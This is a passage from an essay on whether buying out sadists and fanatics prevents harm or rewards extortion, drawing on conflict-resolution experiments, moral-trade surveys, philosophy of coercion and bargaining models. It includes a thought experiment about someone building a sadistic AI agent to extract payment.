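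Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) tested this among people with much more at stake. For *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, they surveyed 601 Jewish settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, all in the West Bank and Gaza. Half the students identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller Islamist group.

Everyone in the experiments opposed the compromises on offer. The researchers called participants moral absolutists if they opposed a compromise no matter how much their people might gain in return. Among the settlers, 46% were absolutists about giving up any part of the Land of Israel. Among the students, 54% were absolutists about both Jerusalem and the Palestinian refugees' right to return to their former homes in Israel. Roughly 80% of the refugees were absolutists about the right of return.

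The researchers then randomly assigned each participant one of three versions of a peace deal. In one experiment with settlers, the basic version had Israel give up 99% of the West Bank and accept a Palestinian state, without taking in any refugees. The second added $1 billion a year from the United States for a hundred years. In the third, the Palestinians instead gave up their claim to a right of return, which is sacred to them. This concession was purely symbolic, because the basic deal already kept the refugees out of Israel.

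The students had similar choices. In one experiment they considered recognising the Jewish people's sacred and historic right to Israel. Some read that in return Israel would pay Palestine $1 billion a year for ten years, and others that Israel would recognise the Palestinians' right to a state and apologise for the wrongs done to them.

The extra benefits reduced opposition among people who were not absolutists, as an economist would expect, but increased anger, disgust and support for violence against the deal among absolutists. The increase also appeared when the researchers offered settlers a life free of war and terrorism instead of money, so distaste for cash doesn't fully explain it.

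Symbolic concessions softened the absolutists' reactions. The students' odds of intense anger and disgust fell by about half, as did the refugees' odds of feeling joy on hearing of a suicide attack. The settlers' odds of intense support for violence fell by three quarters. The participants did not think these deals were more likely to succeed, which suggests that they cared about the concession for its own sake.

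These experiments are good evidence that a larger offer can make things worse, but weaker evidence that a symbolic offer can close a deal. The deals were hypothetical. Ginges and colleagues also measured emotions and support for violence, but a buyer needs the seller to accept, and an absolutist who is less angry about a deal may still refuse it. The fall in the settlers' average support for violence was also borderline statistically significant.

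### What a believer might accept

Some leaders have talked about sacred values much as the respondents did. Ghazi Hamad, a Hamas spokesman whom Ginges and colleagues quote, wanted an Israeli apology for the events of 1948 before any negotiation over the right of return. Isaac Ben Israel, a retired Israeli general, thought a deal was possible once Hamas recognised Israel as a Jewish state. In *Reframing Sacred Values*, Scott Atran and the political scientist Robert Axelrod compare interviews with leaders on both sides with surveys of their publics, and suggest several ways to overcome such barriers.

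Other leaders have ruled out any deal. Ramadan Shallah, the head of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, told Atran and Axelrod in 2009 that he would "never accept the existence of a state of Israel". *What Sustains Wars* (2025), a review of research on people who fight for sacred causes, includes the interview and warns that programmes to buy off committed extremists could well backfire, and that punishing them could too.

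Material benefits can still win over the wider public. *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict* (2025) tested elements of possible peace deals on representative samples of Israelis and Palestinians. Of 256 combinations, both groups preferred 55 to the status quo. The most popular combinations offered practical improvements such as freedom of movement and prisoner releases, but also free access to holy sites and recognition of Israel as the nation state of the Jewish people. These results are consistent with the earlier experiments because they describe whole populations, and absolutists are only a part of each. They also suggest that a buyer should present practical benefits as part of a settlement rather than offer money for the sacred thing itself.

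Tomasik finds research of this kind encouraging. People seem more willing to give up one sacred value in exchange for another, so a buyer needs "more than a single common currency of exchange". A buyer might apologise for past persecution, officially recognise a creed or give its followers a holy site. An apology also has the advantage that nobody can use it to hurt anyone.

But the absolutists in these experiments cared about land, recognition and return, and no experiment has tested what would persuade someone to give up what they see as a duty to torture. Someone who believes in punishment might be most satisfied by an admission that the victims deserve it, which a decent buyer could hardly make. Buyers have sacred values too, and may think it wrong to bargain over torture at all.

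A fanatic's own religion may offer a better reason to stop than payment does. Althaus and colleagues point out that in Christianity and Islam judgment belongs to God alone, so most believers would regard a man-made hell as blasphemy. A fanatic who came to agree would have a sacred reason to stop, and no one would need to pay. However, Althaus and colleagues are not optimistic about changing fanatics' minds, because they think many fanatics want above all to see their existing beliefs vindicated and would regard any improvement on them as heresy.

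### How firmly people want a hell

The survey described in the first section may give some idea of how common such believers are. Depending on the country, 11–25% of respondents consistently favoured creating a hell. Althaus and colleagues also asked whether people would personally create a system that made those who deserved it feel unbearable pain forever. In three countries, 7–11% consistently said they would, and in the other three, 16–23% did. More than half of all respondents thought that at least 1% of humanity deserved such pain, and a quarter thought that at least 7% did.

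Nobody asked these people what they would accept to give up the idea, but their other answers suggest that many did not hold it firmly. In the Pakistani sample, 51% agreed that people should create a hell, but only 25% agreed and also chose "forever" when asked how long the suffering should last. Only 10.5% gave both of those answers and also said that at least 1% of humanity deserved it. This sample was also the least reliable, as only 13% of the people in it had passed the checks for attention and honesty. Stricter checks across all six countries left 748 people, whose answers were similar but somewhat less punitive.

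The survey also gives weak evidence about motives. Support for a hell had a correlation of 0.25 with a standard measure of sadism (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), and correlations of 0.26 to 0.37 with several statements of fanatical belief. The strongest was with the view that society should always follow the respondent's core principles, whether or not other people agree. If anything, then, wanting a hell goes with dogmatism slightly more than with cruelty, which makes a buyer's task harder because sadists are easier to buy off than fanatics. But none of these correlations is strong, and many people who favoured a hell must have been neither sadists nor fanatics.

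Few respondents would go to the trouble of building a hell today, but Althaus and colleagues point out that powerful AI could make acting on a wish as easy as telling the AI what you want. Even a passing wish could then do enormous harm. People with such weakly held wishes should also be the easiest to buy out, provided that the offer reaches them before they act, because they would probably give up the hell for something like a better house.

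### Trading with political opponents

The best evidence on whether moral opponents will trade at all comes from American voters. In *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, an early draft, the political scientist Krzysztof Pelc describes two experiments based on Ord's example of the cancelled donations. In the first, 2,244 Americans imagined having $100 to give, some to a political party and others to an organisation on one side of the abortion debate, while a person called Taylor was about to give $100 to the opposite side. In the party version, 86.2% agreed that both would instead give to a charity such as a children's hospital. In the abortion version, 73% agreed.

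Pelc's second experiment tried to make the deal less attractive. It took place in the last days of the 2024 presidential campaign, with 2,139 Democrats and Republicans, and the money would go to public parks. Even so, 83% agreed. Support was 88% among moderate partisans and 78% among strong ones, and it was almost the same whether the other person was a moderate or a strong partisan.

Pelc's model helps explain why trust matters so much in these trades. Let γ be the value a partisan places on a dollar for their own party, and α the value they place on a dollar for parks. A dollar for the other party counts as −γ. If two opposing partisans each give $100 to their own parties, the gifts cancel and each gets 0. If both give to parks, each gets 200α, so even the most extreme partisan gains from a deal that both sides keep. But if one gives to parks and the other then gives to their party, the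 cheater gets 100γ + 100α. This exceeds 200α whenever γ is greater than α, and the difference grows with γ, so people with strong views have the most to gain by cheating.

The respondents seem to have seen the problem. When Pelc asked for their main reservation about the deal, 27% of those given the party version and 23% of those given the abortion version said they did not trust Taylor. Only 4% said the party deal would betray their beliefs, compared with 12% for the abortion deal. Reading that members of Congress routinely exchange votes made people less willing to trade, though Pelc had expected it to make moral trade seem normal. The effect was stronger among people who judge actions by duty and absent among those who judge by results, so the comparison may have reminded the first group that they disapprove of bargaining over principles.

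In the abstract of a later version, *Moral Trade Under Polarization*, Pelc adds that moral trade may make people more tolerant of the other side. In the early draft, this effect was positive but not statistically significant. The main result in both versions is that large majorities are open to trade.

### From voters to fanatics

The share of Pelc's respondents who would sell, four in five, is not a safe estimate for fanatics. The respondents were giving up an imaginary $100 donation, and they could still vote, campaign and donate as they liked afterwards. A fanatic who accepted a buyout would give up the means of doing what matters most to them, perhaps forever. Willingness also seemed to fall as commitment grew. Strong partisans were less willing than moderates, believers were less willing than atheists, and among believers, those for whom religion mattered most were the least willing.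 The absolutists in the West Bank and Gaza, who became angrier when the offer was higher, are probably a better guide to fanatics than American voters are.

Studies of actual extremists have the opposite limitation. A 2026 review, *Prestige, Pride, and Belief*, covers two brain-imaging studies in which people said how willing they were to fight and die for various values. Parts of the brain involved in weighing pros and cons were less active when the values were sacred. This fits the idea that such people do not calculate a price. But the researchers chose participants for their extreme views, so we can infer little from the finding about the ordinary members of a movement.

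Those ordinary members could matter a great deal to a buyer. Althaus and colleagues note that fanatical movements include true believers, people who go along with the group, and cynics who joined for their own advantage. The last two kinds might well sell their shares if they could do so safely, but true believers sometimes kill those who compromise. A Jewish extremist, Yigal Amir, murdered the Israeli prime minister Yitzhak Rabin in 1995, and Islamist militants murdered the Egyptian president Anwar Sadat, because both leaders had made concessions for peace. An owner whose AI systems supplied all the labour would depend less on armed followers, and so might be freer to sell than Rabin or Sadat was to make peace.

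### Promises from fanatics

A seller who accepts a price may still break the agreement. Althaus and colleagues argue that people believe fanatics' threats more readily than their promises. If a fanatic who considers you a heretic threatened to kill you unless you helped, you would probably believe the threat, because fanatics have killed many heretics. You would doubt the same person's offer to protect you in return for your help, because they would still think you deserved to die. Althaus and colleagues think this probably applies to malevolent people in general.

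In one of their examples, Finland refused to give Stalin some small islands in 1939, partly because the Finns expected him to use them to demand more, and war followed. In 1941 Hitler invaded the Soviet Union despite their non-aggression pact. These cases illustrate the argument but don't prove it, since governments without a fanatical creed have broken treaties too, and the authors don't compare how often each kind does so. Some creeds also treat oaths as sacred, and their believers might keep a promise that a cynic would break.

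A doubtful promise can still be worth buying if it is cheap. In the ten-unit example, preventing all the harm was worth 1,000 units to the buyer. If the seller offered only a promise, and the buyer thought there was a 10% chance the seller would keep it, the promise would be worth 100 units. That is far more than the 5 units the harmless goods cost, but 500 units would be too much to pay. A buyer who distrusts the seller should therefore offer little for promises and save larger sums for resources that the seller hands over at once.

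Distrust also limits what fanatics can gain from threats. Althaus and colleagues think that believable threats give fanatics more bargaining power, and that is surely true when fanatics want an enemy to stay away. But when fanatics demand payment, victims have little reason to pay unless they also trust the promise that paying will prevent the harm.

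## When a purchase is really a ransom

Even a seller who keeps every promise may be selling something that nobody should have to buy. Tobias Baumann, who studies how to prevent large-scale suffering, gives an example in *Factors of extortion scenarios*. Alice and Bob have $10,000 each. Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money but cost her $500 to press. She threatens to press it unless he sends her $1,000. If Bob pays, Alice ends up with $11,000 and Bob with $9,000. If he refuses and she presses the button, she has $9,500 and he has nothing.

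Now suppose Alice has $9,500 and a lorry. Bob has no money, but he has a crop that will rot unless someone takes it to market, where it would fetch $10,500. Alice offers to deliver it for $1,500. If Bob agrees, she ends up with $11,000 and he with $9,000. If he refuses, she has $9,500 and he has nothing. All four figures are the same as before, but this time Alice is doing honest business.

The two cases differ only in the default, which is what would have happened if nobody had made or expected a deal. In the button case, Alice would have left the button alone and Bob would have kept his $10,000, so paying her leaves him $1,000 worse off. In the other case, the crop would have rotted, so hiring the lorry leaves him $9,000 better off. Trade makes both sides better off than the default. Extortion means demanding payment by threatening to make the other party worse off than the default. Baumann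 defines it in much the same way and adds that carrying out the threat usually leaves the threatener worse off, or at least brings no benefit.

These definitions are easy to apply to a button and a lorry but much harder to apply to a sadist, because people disagree about what the default is.

### What the seller would have done anyway

Baumann admits that the notion of a default is vague. One definition he considers is "what you would have done if you were just maximizing your own utility". Alice gains nothing by pressing the button, so her default is to leave it alone. A sadist who enjoys torture would do it anyway, so an offer to stop for payment is a trade.

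Baumann also gives an example that this definition handles badly. Some countries punish people who fail to help in an emergency. A complete egoist would walk past an injured stranger by default, so the law threatens to make the egoist worse off than the default, which technically makes it extortion. But most people have good reason to want such laws. Baumann therefore wonders whether we should instead ask if a practice leaves the average person better or worse off than they would be without it.

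### What the seller has a right to do

The American philosopher Robert Nozick took a different approach in his 1969 essay "Coercion". He distinguished threats from offers by comparing a proposal with a baseline, the "normal or natural or expected course of events". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the method with a robber and a travel agent, who each propose one outcome if you pay and another if you don't. The test is whether the outcome you like less is worse than the baseline. The robber is making a threat because people who keep their valuables don't normally get hurt, while the travel agent is making an offer because people don't normally get a holiday without paying for it.

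The word "expected" can refer either to what people predict or to what they have a right to expect. In Nozick's best-known example, a slave owner beats a slave every morning for no reason, then one day says he will skip the next beating if the slave performs a certain task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires, because the owner should not beat the slave at all. When the two baselines differ, Nozick uses the one the recipient would prefer. The slave would prefer the moral baseline, so the owner is making a threat.

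Nozick's rule sometimes uses the predicted baseline instead of the moral one. *Power conferring legal rules as coercive offers?* recounts his example of a drug dealer who usually sells an addict a dose for $20 and one day demands that the addict also do an unpleasant task. Morally, the dealer should supply nothing. But the addict would prefer the usual sale to no sale, so Nozick suggests that the new demand is a threat.

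Alan Wertheimer's book *Coercion* (1987) sets the recipient's preferences aside. A proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave you worse off than you ought to be, which often means that the other person would violate your rights. A threat is coercive only if you also have no reasonable choice but to give in. Kiener's encyclopedia entry *Coercion* describes this second condition as being morally entitled to give in. You are not entitled to kill a person to stop someone from trampling your flowers, but you may be entitled to damage a car to stop someone from cutting off your arm.

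Wertheimer's first condition concerns the rights of the person who receives the threat, but someone who buys out a sadist is usually a bystander, and the rights at stake belong to the victims. This shouldn't make the demand any less of a threat. A kidnapper who demands money from a parent is plainly extorting the parent, even though the rights he would violate are the child's. A test based on rights therefore has to include the rights of everyone the seller would hurt.

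### Four sellers

Suppose four people each hold prisoners and ask for money to leave them unharmed. The first is a sadist and a sincere harm-doer, meaning someone who would do the harm even if nobody could pay them to stop. The second has no feelings about the prisoners but says he will torture them unless someone pays. He is a strategic threatener, meaning someone who threatens or prepares harm only to get paid. The third doesn't enjoy cruelty either, but builds an AI agent that does, puts it in charge of the prisoners and waits for offers. The fourth believes God requires the torture.

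| Seller | Judged by what would happen now without payment | Judged by what would have happened if nobody had expected payment | Judged by rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadist | Trade | Trade | Extortion |
| Indifferent actor | Extortion | Extortion | Extortion |
| Builder of a sadistic AI agent | Trade | Extortion | Extortion |
| Believer | Trade | Trade | Extortion, if the believer demands payment |

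The indifferent actor is the easiest to judge, although Baumann's definition doesn't fully resolve the case. If torture and restraint suit him equally well, maximizing his own utility doesn't determine which he chooses. *Coercion* (2026), a handout for a university ethics course, addresses the same difficulty with an example based on Nozick's essay. An employer announces that the factory will close if its workers vote for a union. If the employer would rather stay open, or doesn't mind either way, and has decided on closure to influence the vote, the announcement is a threat. If the employer would rather close and is only telling the workers so, it is a warning. The indifferent actor plans torture because it would make refusal painful, so he is making a threat.

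The handout marks one version as disputed, in which the employer really would close the factory but announces it in the hope of changing the vote. The sadist is in the same position, since he has already decided on the torture and mentions it to get money. In a similar case, a teacher tells a lazy student to expect a fail, hoping to change the student's behaviour, but would fail a lazy student anyway. Nozick's intuition is that the teacher is giving a warning.

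The sadist, however, has no stronger rights than the slave owner. His torture is not permissible just because his habits and sincerity make it more predictable. Nozick considers this kind of seller in *Anarchy, State and Utopia* (1974). He argues that a writer who comes across someone's secret while researching a book may charge for leaving it out, but only as much as the omission would cost in royalties. In Harstad's forest example, the same rule would reduce the price from 5.5 to 1. Nozick allows that a writer who delights in revealing secrets may charge differently. In his view, though, someone running a protection racket has no claim to any payment, "even if he is sadistic and enjoys his work", because he had no right to do the harm.

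The believer thinks that the prisoners deserve to suffer and that the buyer is trying to bribe him to neglect a duty. Applying a rights test means judging him mistaken, which seems safe enough in the case of torture, though he would hardly agree to a contract that said so. Rights can show that a seller deserves no payment, but extortion also requires a demand, and the believer may not have made one. If a buyer arrives uninvited and offers a holy relic in exchange for the prisoners, nobody is extorting anybody, even though the torture would be a terrible wrong. The same is true of a sadist who had never thought of selling until a buyer approached him.

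### The date of the default

In the AI builder's case, what would have happened anyway depends on which point in time we start from. Suppose he builds an agent with a taste for cruelty and an even stronger wish to see him grow rich, then gives it 10 units of resources and makes sure he can't take them back. If nobody pays, the agent really will spend everything on harm, because it likes harm.

In the earlier ten-unit example, that outcome left the buyer with a total of −10. If the buyer instead pays 500 units, roughly what two equal bargainers would settle on, and receives the agent's 10, the total is 500. Once the agent makes its offer, then, a deal is worth 510 to the buyer. But if the builder had never thought of the scheme, he would have spent his 10 units on ordinary things, and the buyer would have had 990 units with no harm to prevent, which is 490 more than the deal leaves.

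The builder made the agent only because he expected buyers, so the default has to be the situation before the agent existed. If the default were the situation at the moment of sale, anyone could make extortion count as trade by first creating an agent that sincerely wanted to do the harm.

Nozick's test in *Anarchy, State and Utopia* gives the same answer. He applies it to a neighbour like Kaufman's, who plans to build something ugly. If everyone knew it was impossible to pay people to abandon such plans, you would be worse off with a neighbour who really wanted the building, because you couldn't buy him out. You would lose nothing if he had drawn up the plan only to be paid to drop it, because then he would never have bothered. Likewise, the builder of the sadistic agent wouldn't have built it if nobody could pay for its restraint.

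In *Coercive Wage Offers* (1981), David Zimmerman disagrees with Nozick about whether coercion is an essentially moral idea, but his baseline also depends on how the situation arose. In an example described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an employer offers starvation wages to a destitute person on an island. The job is better than nothing. But if the person is destitute only because the employer stops anyone from building boats, Zimmerman compares the wage with what the person could have had on the mainland. The AI builder has likewise created the danger that makes his offer attractive.

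An earlier date isn't always better. A shopkeeper who raises prices leaves customers worse off than they were last year, but is only making them a worse offer. *Coercion* (2026), another handout from the same course, gives this as the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's objection to using the normal course of events as a baseline. The right date seems to be just before the seller first acted in the hope of being paid for restraint. A lifelong sadist may never have done so. But someone else might take up cruelty at twenty because buyers were paying cruel people to stop, and love it by forty. He would then be sincere, and a buyer who examined only his present wishes could not tell him apart from the lifelong sadist.

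Motives can also be mixed. Let *p* be the probability that the builder would have made the agent even with no prospect of a sale. The buyer's expected total under the default is then

−10*p* + 990(1 − *p*) = 990 − 1,000*p*.

Paying 500 units leaves the buyer with 500, which is better than the default only if *p* is above 49%. If the price were 50 units, the buyer would have 950 left, and *p* would need to be only just above 4%. A buyer can therefore tolerate much more doubt about a seller's history when the price is low.

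None of this settles whether to pay. Once the agent exists, the prisoners will suffer unless someone pays it or stops it, regardless of why it was built. The builder's motives matter mainly because other people may copy him if the scheme works. They also bear on Baumann's question of whether a practice benefits the average person. Buying people out could do so if nearly all the sellers are lifelong sadists, but not if most of them are builders.

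### The argument against paying

Some people would refuse to pay any of these four sellers, however low the price. They argue that nobody is entitled to torture prisoners, and that paying someone not to do it wrongly treats their restraint as a favour, when they already owe it to others. They conclude that paying is wrong, or that it makes the payer complicit, because the payer joins a trade in other people's safety.

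Only the believer would reject the first premise. Nozick thinks we sometimes owe people compensation for stopping them from doing dangerous things. If a society forbids an epileptic to drive, the people who are safer as a result should compensate him for the disadvantage, since nearly everyone else may drive. But you owe nothing to a man you stop, in self-defence, from playing Russian roulette on you. The sadist's case is like the Russian roulette case.

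The premise about favours is much weaker. Someone who hands a wallet to a robber doesn't agree that the robber had a right to it. Nozick remarks in another context that if I promise you I won't murder someone, I don't give you the right to stop me, because you already had it, but I do take on an additional obligation to you. A buyout could work the same way, and the contract could even state that the seller never had any right to do the harm.

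However, the buyer can't fully control how other people interpret the deal. If such purchases became routine, with published prices and courts to enforce them, people might start to regard the ability to torture as an asset like any other. That would be harmful, though in most cases surely less harmful than the torture.

Whether a buyer is complicit depends largely on what the sadist can do with the payment. If the buyer hands over ordinary resources and the sadist spends them on new victims, the buyer has contributed to those victims' suffering. A buyer who pays in goods that can't be used to hurt anyone has at worst enriched a bad person. Few people would call parents accomplices for paying to get their kidnapped child back.

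Wertheimer's second condition also suggests that even a serious threat doesn't entitle the person under pressure to do just anything to escape it. A buyer may be entitled to give up a large part of their own fortune, but not to give the seller a different group of prisoners or a planet where other people live.

### What the victims would want

The obvious objection to the argument against paying is that it leaves out the prisoners. The seller owes restraint to them before anyone else, so refusing to pay would be a strange way to honour their rights when only payment would protect them. Nearly all of them would presumably want the buyer to pay. Similarly, Nozick's slave has good reason to resent the owner's proposal, but may still be wise to do the task to avoid the beating.

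This reply seems right about people in danger now. It is less convincing about people who might become victims later because the payment made seizing them profitable. A buyer who appeals to victims' interests has to count theirs too.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner raises a different doubt in *The threat of intergenerational extortion* (2017). One of the proposals he objects to is the philosopher John Broome's plan to limit climate change without sacrifice by the present generation. People alive now would cut their emissions and compensate themselves by leaving less of other kinds of wealth to their descendants. The descendants would inherit fewer buildings and machines but a much better climate, and would be better off overall. Broome did not think this was the fairest arrangement, but he hoped governments would agree to it more easily than to one that required sacrifices.

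Suppose emissions benefit the present generation by 10 and harm future people by 100. Under Broome's plan, the present generation gives up the emissions and receives 15 in compensation. Compared with continued emissions, the present generation gains 5 and future people gain 85. Compared with a world in which the present generation stopped emitting without compensation, it gains 15 and future people lose 15. The plan looks like a trade in the first comparison, but in the second it looks like a payment to people for ending damage they had no right to do.

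Gardiner takes the second view and warns against buying off, or even joining, a "climate Mafia". The present generation is more like the sadist than the AI builder in one respect, because nobody burns petrol in the hope that their great-grandchildren will pay them to stop. But it is harder to say what rights the present generation has, because everyone has to emit some greenhouse gas, whereas nobody needs to torture anyone.

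According to Gardiner, appealing to what future people are entitled to probably can't capture the whole problem. The paper also questions how much influence welfare and distributive justice should have. Either value could lead someone astray. A person who cares only about total welfare will approve of paying any extortionist who asks for less than the damage would cost. If the extortionist is poorer than the victims, as the present generation may be compared with its descendants, a person who cares only about equality might even welcome the payment, a situation the paper's subtitle describes as a mafia posing as Robin Hood.

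The appeal to the prisoners' interests is an argument of this kind, since it recommends paying whenever the price is lower than the harm. But Gardiner's objection is especially strong in the climate case, because one generation would set the price, collect the money and accept the deal on behalf of people who don't yet exist. A buyer who pays a sadist with their own resources does none of those things. A government that paid with distant galaxies, which later generations might have wanted, would be much closer to the climate case.

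### Does the sadist's pleasure count?

A buyout may also seem to treat cruelty as a legitimate pleasure, because it compensates the seller for giving it up. Utilitarians have long faced a similar difficulty. If the right action is the one that produces the greatest total satisfaction, a large enough audience could justify torture. For example, if a thousand spectators each gained 1 point of satisfaction from watching and the victim lost 500, the show would raise the total by 500 points.

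The economist John Harsanyi, himself a utilitarian, rejected this conclusion in a 1977 essay, "Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour". Harsanyi argued that sadism, envy, resentment and malice should have no weight at all when we add up people's preferences. In his view, our moral obligations to one another rest on general goodwill, and goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help that person hurt someone else out of malice. The sadist remains a member of the moral community, and his other wishes still count. (A believer who takes no pleasure in punishment fits Harsanyi's list less neatly.)

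A buyer can accept all of this and still make a deal. To agree on a price, the buyer has to know what the sadist will accept, but doesn't have to value the sadist's pleasure. The buyer's total in the ten-unit example included none of the sadist's points. Under Harsanyi's rule, even someone adding up everyone's welfare could count the 12 points the sadist got from harmless goods and give no weight to the 10 he would have got from cruelty.

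Even if we give a preference no moral weight, it still affects how much its holder can demand. A sadist who would get 20 points from the same cruelty instead of 10 could hold out for at least 8.3 units of harmless goods instead of 4.2. This complicates any attempt at a fair settlement among people with very different values, such as a treaty to divide the resources of space. If the negotiators start from what each party would do without a treaty, the sadist receives extra resources for being a sadist. He receives nothing extra if they start from what each party has a right to do, but then he may refuse to sign.

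## How paying can produce more threats

A settlement that gives sadists extra resources for being sadists gives other people a reason to become sadists, or at least to look like them. Any buyer with a reputation for paying creates the same incentive. People can respond to such a buyer in several ways, some much more harmful than others.

The easiest way to get paid for restraint is to fake a threat. Someone with no wish to hurt anyone can claim to have one and ask for money not to act on it. If the buyer refuses, nothing happens, so pretenders cost the buyer only money. Ord points out that Paul's real plans about eating meat would be especially hard to establish if people knew he was interested in moral trade and many such trades concerned vegetarianism. If many buyers paid people to refrain from cruelty, it would be just as hard to tell whether someone who claimed to be cruel really was.

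Real sadists can exaggerate how much it would take to stop them. Suppose stopping each one is worth 100 to the buyer. Two thirds would stop for 20 and the rest only for 60, but they all ask for 60 and the buyer can't tell them apart. Paying everyone 60 would gain the buyer 40 per sadist. Offering 20 and refusing to go higher would gain 80 from each of the two thirds who accept, or about 53 per sadist overall. The buyer therefore does better with the low offer, but a third of the sadists go ahead with cruelty that the buyer would have paid 60 to prevent if it could have identified them.

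Owners can also increase their ability to do harm. Someone who already holds prisoners can capture more, or build machines to hurt them, so that the buyer has more harm to prevent. If the sale then falls through, the owner still has the extra prisoners and the machines.

Others may create new destructive aims, like the man in the last section who built a sadistic AI agent so that he could be paid to restrain it. In Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill warns that groups could also modify themselves, or make binding commitments, to produce things that others regard as bad unless those others hand over resources. Someone who has edited his own desires in this way would pass any test of sincerity, because he really would do the harm if nobody paid him.

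Finally, someone who has already been paid can demand more. Suppose a sadist holds prisoners whose torture would be as bad for the buyer as losing 100, and each year he demands another 20 to spare them. After five years the buyer has paid 100, and the sadist still has the prisoners. The buyer can't recover those payments, so in the sixth year he faces the same choice as in the first, between losing 20 and losing 100. Buying the prisoners' freedom outright would end the demands, unless the sadist used the money to capture more people.

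### Ten sadists and forty impostors

Pretence is the easiest of these responses to quantify. Suppose ten sincere harm-doers would each do 100 units of harm, and each will stop for a payment of 20 units but no less. The buyer spends 200 units to prevent 1,000 units of harm, a net gain of 800.

Now suppose anyone else can pass for a sadist at a cost of 5, which might cover a forged history and some menacing letters. An impostor who collects 20 makes a profit of 15. If the buyer can't tell impostors from sadists and pays them all, each impostor takes 20 off the gain. With *n* impostors the gain is

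800 − 20*n*,

which reaches zero when there are 40 of them.

Threatening letters alone may not convince the buyer. If each impostor also does 2 units of real harm, each one reduces the buyer's gain by 22 units, and the gain disappears at about 36 impostors. Together, these people, who would otherwise have hurt nobody, will have done about 72 units of harm.

The number in the example could keep rising past 36 or 40, since the next impostor would still make a profit. A buyer might therefore cap the budget at 200 and divide it equally among everyone who applies. People would then keep applying until a share was worth no more than the 5 it costs to imitate a sadist, which happens at 40 applicants. But the ten real sadists won't stop for 5, so they would turn down their shares and carry on. The buyer would have paid 200 to 40 impostors without preventing any harm.

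Whether paying attracts impostors depends mostly on how the price compares with the cost of imitating a sadist. If real sadists would stop for less than that cost, impostors would lose money and stay away. Sadists who are satisfied with little are therefore both cheaper and safer to buy out. A buyer who pays generously, or who publicizes how much the harm matters to them, attracts more impostors.

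The buyer could ask for proof of sadism, but the most convincing proof is a record of hurting people. Suppose the buyer pays only those who have done at least 10 units of harm, and this deters every impostor. If the ten sadists do that harm to qualify, the buyer's gain falls from 800 to 700. By this measure, the result is much better than paying 40 impostors, but the buyer has in effect commissioned 100 units of harm.

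The buyer's accounts overstate the damage in one respect, because the 20 that goes to an impostor isn't lost. If he is otherwise an ordinary person, he will spend it on ordinary things. Someone who cared about everyone's welfare equally might count only the 5 he wasted on the imitation and the 2 of harm he did. By that count, the scheme would be worthwhile until there were about 114 impostors. A buyer who had better uses for the money would set the limit somewhere in between.

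### Learning to want the harm

Impostors depend on a buyer who can't see their motives. But paying for restraint can go wrong even when both sides know everything about each other, as in Harstad's forest model. The owner spares the forest only if a payment seems likely, and the buyer pays only if felling seems likely. Each therefore acts partly at random, with odds that leave the other indifferent between their two options.

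Harstad gives these odds in the 2013 text. As before, C is the owner's gain from felling, E is the buyer's loss if the forest goes, and P is the price. Let δ be the value today of one unit received next period. If the buyer neither gains nor loses by owning the forest as such, the chance that the buyer pays in any period is

C/(P − C) × (1 − δ)/δ,

and if the buyer doesn't pay, the chance that the owner fells the forest is

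(1 − δ)P/(E − δP).

In the earlier example, C was 1, E was 10 and P was 5.5. If δ is 0.95, then in each period the buyer has a 1.2% chance of paying and the owner has a 5.8% chance of felling.

The buyer pays just often enough to make the owner indifferent between felling now, which brings C, and waiting another period. The owner's position at the start is therefore worth C/δ, or about 1.05, however much the buyer values the forest. If the buyer comes to value the forest twice as much, the price rises from 5.5 to 10.5, but the buyer pays less than half as often, and the owner gains nothing on average. If the owner instead doubles the profit from felling, perhaps by building roads or finding new customers for timber, the owner's position doubles in value and the buyer's chance of paying in each period rises to 2.6%.

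Harstad notes in a footnote that earning income from the standing forest lowers the owner's total expected payoff. The income makes felling less tempting, so the buyer pays less often, and the owner loses more from this than the forest brings in. An owner would therefore refuse to develop tourism even if it cost nothing.

In such a market, someone who held prisoners would earn more if he came to enjoy cruelty more, and less if he grew fond of them. A strategic threatener, who gains nothing from the harm itself, would earn almost nothing, because C is close to zero and the buyer hardly ever pays. He would therefore have a strong incentive to develop a real taste for cruelty, or to build an agent that had one.

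Slow payment partly protects the buyer from people who threaten only for money, but it harms the victims. The smaller C is, the less likely anyone is to ever buy the forest. If a boycott of its timber halved the owner's profit from felling, the forest's chance of surviving would fall from about 15% to 9% (with very short periods), even though the buyer would get a slightly better price. Trying to make cruelty less rewarding could backfire in the same way.

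When the goods can be divided, the odds can be read as fractions, with the owner felling about 6% of the remaining trees in each period while waiting for an offer. Harstad illustrates gradual destruction with a Roman legend. A woman offered King Tarquinius Superbus nine books of prophecy at a steep price, and he declined. She burned three and asked the same price for the other six. When he refused again, she burned three more, and he then paid the original price for the last three. Someone holding many prisoners could bargain the same way, carrying out some of the threats while waiting for payment.

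Harstad's model starts with a hostage already taken and predicts whether it will survive. Harstad sets aside how commitment, reputation and uncertainty affect the incentive to take hostages in the first place, a question that matters a great deal here. The model also assumes that the buyer knows C exactly, which a buyer of restraint from cruelty would not. The 2011 version of the paper concluded that felling would increase if several buyers were interested, but in the 2013 version the stable outcomes are the same with several buyers as with one.

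### The nuisance business

In the 1960s and 1970s, after Ronald Coase published "The Problem of Social Cost" (1960), economists argued about whether payments attract new harm-doers. One of Coase's examples was a court case in which a doctor sued a neighbouring confectioner because noise and vibration from the confectioner's machines disturbed his practice. Coase argued that if bargaining cost nothing, the ruling would not change how the two used their premises. If quiet was worth more to the doctor than the machines were to the confectioner, the confectioner would stop the machines, either because the court ordered it or because the doctor paid him to. Other economists named this result the Coase theorem.

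The idea of victims paying made many people angry. In the survey *The Coase Theorem at Sixty*, the historian of economics Steven Medema (2020) describes critics who complained that potential victims of crime would have to bribe their assailants. William Baumol wrote in 1972 that, by this reasoning, "the murder victim too, is then always an accessory to the crime". Medema replies that the theorem doesn't recommend making victims pay. It only implies that, with costless bargaining, the result is equally efficient whoever pays. The critics worried that others would use the theorem to justify making victims pay, and Medema thinks this is why so many of them wanted to prove it wrong rather than just irrelevant.

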